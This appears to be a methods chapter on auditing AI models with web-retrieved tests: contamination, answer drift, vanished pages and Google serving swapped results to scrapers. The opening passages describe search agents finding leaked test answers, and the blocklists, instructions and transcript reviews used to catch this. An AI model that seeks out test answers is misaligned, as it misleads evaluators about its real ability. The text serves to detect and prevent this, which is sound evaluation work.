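The easiest way to keep a model from finding a copy of the test is to block the websites that host one. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE has 27 patterns, which cover all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, the paper that introduced the test and a single post on X. But a blocklist only includes pages that someone has already found, and new copies can appear later. Blocking a whole site also removes useful pages. Anthropic therefore had a model review every transcript for signs that Claude had found an answer, and people confirmed the flagged cases. An improved version of this review found three cases that the first version had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

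Auditors could also tell the model not to look for the answers. Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in the instructions, which at least makes it easy to tell when a model has broken them. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a safeguard, because a test's integrity can't depend on whether the model being tested obeys. An auditor can give the instructions without relying on them, and should base any claim that a run was clean on the transcripts.

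Some datasets carry a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and exclude it from training. The string does little to stop a search agent. Han and colleagues found that people who reposted HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed it. They also found that requiring registration to download a dataset didn't help once one registered user had uploaded a copy. Keeping the questions private works better, as long as nobody publishes them or the search logs that contain them. Privacy doesn't help with forecasting questions, because news about the outcome is public.

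For forecasting, questions whose outcomes are still unknown are the safest choice, since no page can reveal what hasn't happened yet. But the auditor has to wait for results, and a model's accuracy on questions that settle within two weeks may be a poor guide to its accuracy over five years. The model may also find other people's forecasts and copy them. If it repeats a prediction market's price, it will appear to match human forecasters even if it has no forecasting skill.

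A *frozen snapshot*, a stored and dated copy of pages, lets auditors repeat a test and give every model the same evidence. The auditor has to save the snapshot before the outcome is known and remove any copies of the test. To avoid using today's search rankings, Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking the pages with a simple word-matching formula or a ranking model from the snapshot's period, although either may find worse pages than a modern search engine.

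Tao and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by saving search results. Every two days, they send queries about open questions to four search tools and store the results, which models later read in order. The first release has 150 questions and about 131,000 results. The researchers hide results that show the market price or carry a later date before a model reads them.

With this method, the models can't search for themselves. Another program wrote the queries in advance, so the test measures how well a model reads evidence, not how well it finds it. In the cases where models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. The choice of search tool also changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models they ranked. An auditor who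 saves results from only one tool could therefore mistake a weakness of that tool for a weakness of the model.

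## Drift in facts, pages and search engines

Saved search results let an auditor repeat a test, but they can go out of date. *Drift* is change over time in the facts, the pages or the search engine behind a web-retrieved set. Suppose an auditor stores the question "Who is the mayor of Aldmoor?" with an answer and a link to the invented town's website. An election can make the answer wrong, a website redesign can break the link, and a change at Google can make the same query bring up a newspaper instead. In the error formula, outdated facts add to the wrong-label term, a changed search engine adds to the wrong-sample term, and changed pages can add to either.

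### Answers that go out of date

Jiang and colleagues built their search program to measure how outdated five popular question sets had become. They used only *time-sensitive* questions, whose answers can be checked and can change. For each question, the program looked up the current answer on July 18 or 19, 2025, and eight language models answered it from memory.

Their *drift score* is the share of time-sensitive questions whose stored answer differs from the current one. Their *misleading rate* is the share for which a model gives the current answer and loses the point because the stored answer is different. For example, SelfAware, a set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. These are the published figures, in percent, with the misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini:

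| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive share of the set | Drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

BoolQ's drift score of 64 percent looks odd. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only half the time. The score would mean that most of the answers had flipped in six years.

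Other results in the same paper rule this out. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. Its answer differed from the stored one for 17.1 percent of all the time-sensitive questions and matched it for the other 60.7 percent, so at most 39.3 percent of the stored answers can have been out of date.

There is also a lower limit. Let $T$ be the share of questions on which a model matches the current answer, $S$ the share on which it matches the stored answer, and $M$ the misleading rate. The model matches both answers on $T-M$ of the questions, and only the stored answer on $S-(T-M)$. The stored and current answers differ wherever the model matches just one of them, so

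$$\text{drift score}\;\ge\; M+S-(T-M)\;=\;2M+S-T.$$

When a yes-or-no question has two different answers, a model that always answers yes or no must match one of them, so the two sides should be equal. For BoolQ, the values from the eight models range from 26 to 30 percent, so its real drift score is probably about 30 percent, less than half the published score.

By contrast, the published drift score for Natural Questions is too low. It is 24 percent, but GPT-4o-mini's results imply at least 35 percent. Both published scores match, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same sets. Someone probably copied them from the wrong row. The other three scores fit the limits to within about a percentage point, and small errors in matching answers could explain the difference.

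With these corrections, the stored and current answers disagree on between a quarter and two-fifths of the time-sensitive questions in four of the sets, and on at least 35 percent in Natural Questions. The paper's remark that older sets have drifted more relied on BoolQ, so the corrections remove most of its support.

### Disagreement that isn't drift

Not all of this disagreement comes from changes in the world. The "current" answers also came from search, and reviewers judged only 89.5 percent of them faithful to the evidence. If every unfaithful answer counted as drift, the true figure for Natural Questions would be

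$$\frac{0.351-0.105}{0.895}\approx0.27$$

instead of 0.35. (The published 24 percent would have shrunk to about 15.)

The program could also miss drift. Its instructions told the model to accept a reasonable answer even if the data was not the most recent, and to reject outdated information only if it was more than a decade old. Some "current" answers may therefore have been as old as the stored ones.

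A stored answer can also have been wrong from the start. In a reply to peer reviewers, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The stored answer is yes, but viewers can now watch free with advertisements. However, the accompanying passage describes a paid version without advertisements, which suggests that the ordinary service was already free and that the mismatch is a labeling mistake rather than drift.

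An auditor can estimate how much disagreement has causes other than drift by running the same program on questions whose answers can't change, such as the year a treaty was signed. If the program disagrees with 10 percent of those stored answers, drift probably doesn't explain its disagreement on a similar share of time-sensitive questions.

### How much outdated answers matter

A reviewer pointed out that the drift scores cover only time-sensitive questions. Multiplying the scores by the share of such questions gives the outdated portion of each full set, which ranges from 0.8 percent (TriviaQA) to 8.8 percent (BoolQ). With a drift score of 30 percent, BoolQ's outdated portion falls to about 4 percent. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, because models regularly lose points for correct answers. The reviewer is right about the overall score, but exactly the questions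 that have drifted matter for a claim about how current a model's knowledge is.

Outdated answers can also change which model looks better. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3-8B matched 66.0 percent of the stored answers and Qwen2.5-14B matched 59.1 percent. Against the current answers, Qwen led with 63.8 percent to Llama's 54.2 percent. These questions are about 14 percent of BoolQ, so updating their answers would shift the gap on the whole set by about 2.3 points in Qwen's favor.

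Those results are for questions without BoolQ's passages. When the researchers included the passages, most models moved toward the stored answers. GPT-4o-mini went from matching current answers 4 points more often than stored ones to matching them 15 points less often. BoolQ tests reading, so a model is supposed to answer from the passage. The researchers interpret the shift as outdated text misleading the models, but the old text is a problem only if an auditor uses the score to measure current knowledge.

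Updating the answers is cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 looking up 798 Natural Questions answers, or about 6 cents each, though people would still need to check the ones that changed. Another fix is to put a date in the question. The answer to "Who was mayor of Aldmoor in May 2025?" will not change. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* builds such questions automatically from databases that record when each fact was true. A dated question tests whether a model knows what was true on that date, so an auditor who wants to test current knowledge still needs new questions.

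### Pages that vanish or change

In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center checked a large sample of web pages from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them were no longer accessible, including 38 percent of those from 2013 and 8 percent of those from 2023.

Drift in web pages matters most for test sets made up of links. Researchers often publish a list of links because they don't own the pictures or articles, and each auditor then downloads whatever is still online. Two auditors who use the same list a year apart are testing on different sets of items.

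The loss is unlikely to be random. Suppose a list has 600 links to large websites, where a model scores 80 percent, and 400 to small ones, where it scores 60 percent. The score on the full list is 72 percent. Three years later, 5 percent of the large sites' pages and 40 percent of the small sites' pages have gone, which leaves 570 and 240. The score is now

$$\frac{570\times0.80+240\times0.60}{810}\approx0.741,$$

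so the same model seems to have improved by 2 points. Replacing the dead links with new pages wouldn't necessarily help, because the easiest replacements to find are on large sites.

Edited pages are harder to notice than missing ones because the link still works. Pew counted only inaccessible pages, so its figures leave out edited ones. The database of missile launches described above shows how much a page can change at one address. If an auditor stored an answer from an earlier version of a page, a colleague who checks it against the current page may conclude that the auditor made a mistake.

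Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article at its own permanent address, so auditors can link to the version they used. For other sites, they need to save a copy. They can also save a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the hash, but the hash can't be used to restore the original. For web pages, auditors should hash only the article text, since advertisements change with every visit.

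### Changes in what Google returns

Until September 2025, anyone could get 100 Google results on one page by adding a setting to the web address. Google then removed the setting, so a program now needs ten requests to collect what one used to return. The change affected rank trackers, companies that record where their clients' websites appear in search results. One of them, AccuRanker, limited its tracking to the top 20 results, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

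An auditor who runs an old collection script may get ten results per query instead of the 100 it once returned, with no error message. The shorter list probably also increases the bias toward popular websites.

In August 2026, Google confirmed that it was replacing the addresses in its results with coded links that pass through google.com. A program can't decode these links, so it has to follow each one. According to Derek Perkins, the founder of the rank tracker Nozzle, finding all the addresses in a five-page ranking takes between 500 and 1,000 requests. Google described the change as protection against "evolving forms of abuse", without naming anyone.

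The coded links can break other parts of an audit. If a log holds only these links, a rule like Han and colleagues' search for "huggingface" in page addresses would find nothing, and the test would look clean. Checking pages against blocklists or lists of trusted news outlets also requires the real address.

### Swapped results

The most serious change for auditors began in September 2026. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* (search engine results pages) reports that Google has been sending rank trackers complete, normal-looking pages with the wrong results. On October 4, a search for "white label local seo" returned companies that sell search optimization services. Three days later, the same search returned a steakhouse in Jackson Hole, a directory of county health departments and the US government's website. All nine original sites had disappeared from the first page.

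To identify these pages, Nozzle listed the sites that had been in the top ten for at least 60 percent of each query's searches between August 20 and September 9. It counted a later page as swapped if fewer than half of those sites appeared anywhere in the results and they returned on a later search. By this definition, 8.0 percent of pages since September 13 were swapped, compared with 0.17 percent before. The company had collected 27.5 million pages in that period, and 17.8 million of them had enough history to judge, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*.

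An update with data through October 21 puts the share of swapped searches at 22.6 percent, up from 0.28 percent. The increase is partly because Nozzle now counts a search as swapped if either the first or second page of results is swapped, so the two percentages aren't comparable. In the new series, the share peaked at 43.5 percent on September 30, fell to between 4 and 6 percent in mid-October and rose to 35.7 percent by October 21.

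Nozzle sells ranking data, so it has an interest in blaming Google for errors and in showing that it can detect them, but other companies report the same problem. AccuRanker found swapped results in 40 percent of its first desktop searches on October 24, and in 3.2 percent of desktop queries after its own checks. *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Semrush, another seller of search data, has also confirmed the problem. These companies have a similar stake, but they compete with one another, and a jump from 0.17 to 8 percent is hard to explain as ordinary variation.

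The reason for the swapped results is less certain. Nozzle calls them Google's response to AI companies that collect search results in bulk, and Montti (2026), in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, also suggests that Google may want to deter AI scraping. According to Rijo, Google had made no public statement about the swapped results by October 19. In December, Montti linked them to new reports from Google about its efforts against *distillation*, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. That is circumstantial evidence of a motive. Google might instead be giving suspected bots results from a cheaper ranking system, which could also produce pages that match only one word of a query and would leave an auditor with equally useless data.

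Google has also tried to stop scraping in court. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, accusing it of getting around security measures that protect copyrighted material in those results (DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, 2025, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*). A judge dismissed the claims in July 2026 and an amended version in November, giving Google until November 30 to try again. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that the scraping was lawful. In Reddit's similar suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, the court let most of the claims go ahead, according to Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Auditors who buy results from such services could therefore lose access partway through a series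 of tests.

### A scraped audit that looks normal

When Google refuses a request, the auditor's program reports an error and the auditor can try again. But a page swapped in for the real one arrives without an error, so the program stores it as genuine. Checking the file size won't help either, since the two pages in Nozzle's example were 720 and 728 kilobytes.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of a model's claims, of which 900 are true, with one Google search each. Ordinary results confirm 95 percent of the true claims and none of the false ones. If the auditor counts unconfirmed claims as false, the reported error rate is 14.5 percent. If one search in four instead returns a swapped page that confirms nothing, only about 641 claims are confirmed and the reported error rate rises to 36 percent. An auditor who tested one model in August and an equally accurate one in late September would conclude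 the second was far worse.

Swapped results can also make a model look better. An auditor who searches for copies of test questions, to check whether they could have been in the training data, would miss copies whenever the results were swapped, and the test set would look less contaminated than it is.

No one knows how often auditors are served swapped pages. Rank trackers send enormous numbers of automated searches, while someone who runs a few hundred from an ordinary browser may never see a swapped page. The risk is higher for auditors who buy results from a service that scrapes Google, and depends on how that service collects them.

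Nozzle's method needs several weeks of history, which a new audit query doesn't have. An auditor can instead mix in *control searches*, queries whose usual results are already known. If 8 percent of pages are swapped independently, 40 control searches have a 96 percent chance of including at least one:

$$1-0.92^{40}\approx0.96.$$

Swaps probably come in clusters, for example when Google suspects one internet connection, so the auditor should spread the controls over the whole collection period and every connection used. It also helps to repeat the audit's own searches several days apart, because in Nozzle's updated data, 67.9 percent of swapped searches had their usual sites back within three days. If the same query returns two very different lists, something is wrong, but the auditor can't tell from the difference alone which list is the real one.

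### Telling a changed model from a changed test

Auditors often want to know whether a new model is better than the one before. Suppose an old model scored 80 percent on last year's web-retrieved set, and a new model scores 75 percent on a set collected this year. The new model may be worse, or the new set may be harder. Running both models on both sets separates the two explanations. Here are some invented results, in percent:

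| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 68 |
| New model | 86 | 75 |

The new model is better on both sets, by 6 points on the old one and 7 on the new one. The apparent decline comes from the change of test:

$$75-80=\underbrace{(75-68)}_{\text{change of model}}+\underbrace{(68-80)}_{\text{change of test}}=7-12.$$

The two gains are nearly equal here, but they could differ. If the new model had scored 92 on the old set, a gain of 12 points instead of 6, that would suggest that the old questions or their answers were in its training data. If it had scored only 81, the stored answers might be out of date, so that current answers were marked wrong. The new model may also have an advantage on the new set if the questions concern events that happened after the old model's training ended. In that case, part of the old model's 12-point drop is due to its earlier training cutoff,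 and the new set isn't necessarily harder for other models.

With 500 questions in each set, each score in the table has a margin of error of plus or minus 3 or 4 points, which is too large to distinguish a gain of 6 points from a gain of 7.

The comparison works only if everything else stays the same. The auditor has to use one scorer for all four results, since scorers also change, as the Perspective API did. Models that search the web should run in the same week or use the same frozen snapshot. The old model also has to be available. If its developer has withdrawn it, the auditor can still rescore its saved responses to the old questions but can't test it on the new ones.

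To find out which kind of drift changed the test, the auditor can alter one part of the old set at a time and run the same model on each version. Updating only the stored answers shows the effect of outdated facts. If that raises the new model's score on the old set from 86 to 89, outdated answers had lowered it by 3 points. Downloading the old links again, while keeping the original questions and answers, shows the effect of vanished and edited pages. Repeating the old searches brings in new pages and a new ranking together, so it can't fully isolate the search engine's effect. If the old pages are still online and unchanged but missing from the results, though, the search engine is the likely cause.

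### What to record

These comparisons depend on records that the auditor makes during the first collection.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact query, including punctuation and language | Small changes of wording alter the results |
| The date and time of each search | Facts, pages and rankings all change |
| The city and country, device, sign-in status and safe-search setting | Each of these can change what the engine shows |
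| The search engine, and whether access was through its website, its own API or a reseller | Engines overlap very little, and a reseller may return different results |
| The number of results requested and received | A shortfall reveals that the engine has reduced its depth |
| The rank of every result, including those the auditor rejected | Others can try a different cutoff or filter |
| The final address of each page, after any redirects | Blocklists and checks for leaked answers need it |
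| A copy of the results page and of every page or picture used, with hashes | Others can rerun the test and detect later changes |
| The source of each stored answer and the date someone last checked it | Shows which answers may be out of date |
| The versions of the model and the scorer, and the model's full responses | The auditor can rescore old results |

Auditors rarely lack the storage to keep copies of what they retrieve. At 720 kilobytes each, the first results pages for 1,000 queries take up less than a gigabyte. Copyright can prevent an auditor from publishing the saved articles and pictures, but the auditor can still publish the queries, ranks, web addresses and hashes, and let other researchers inspect the stored copies on request.
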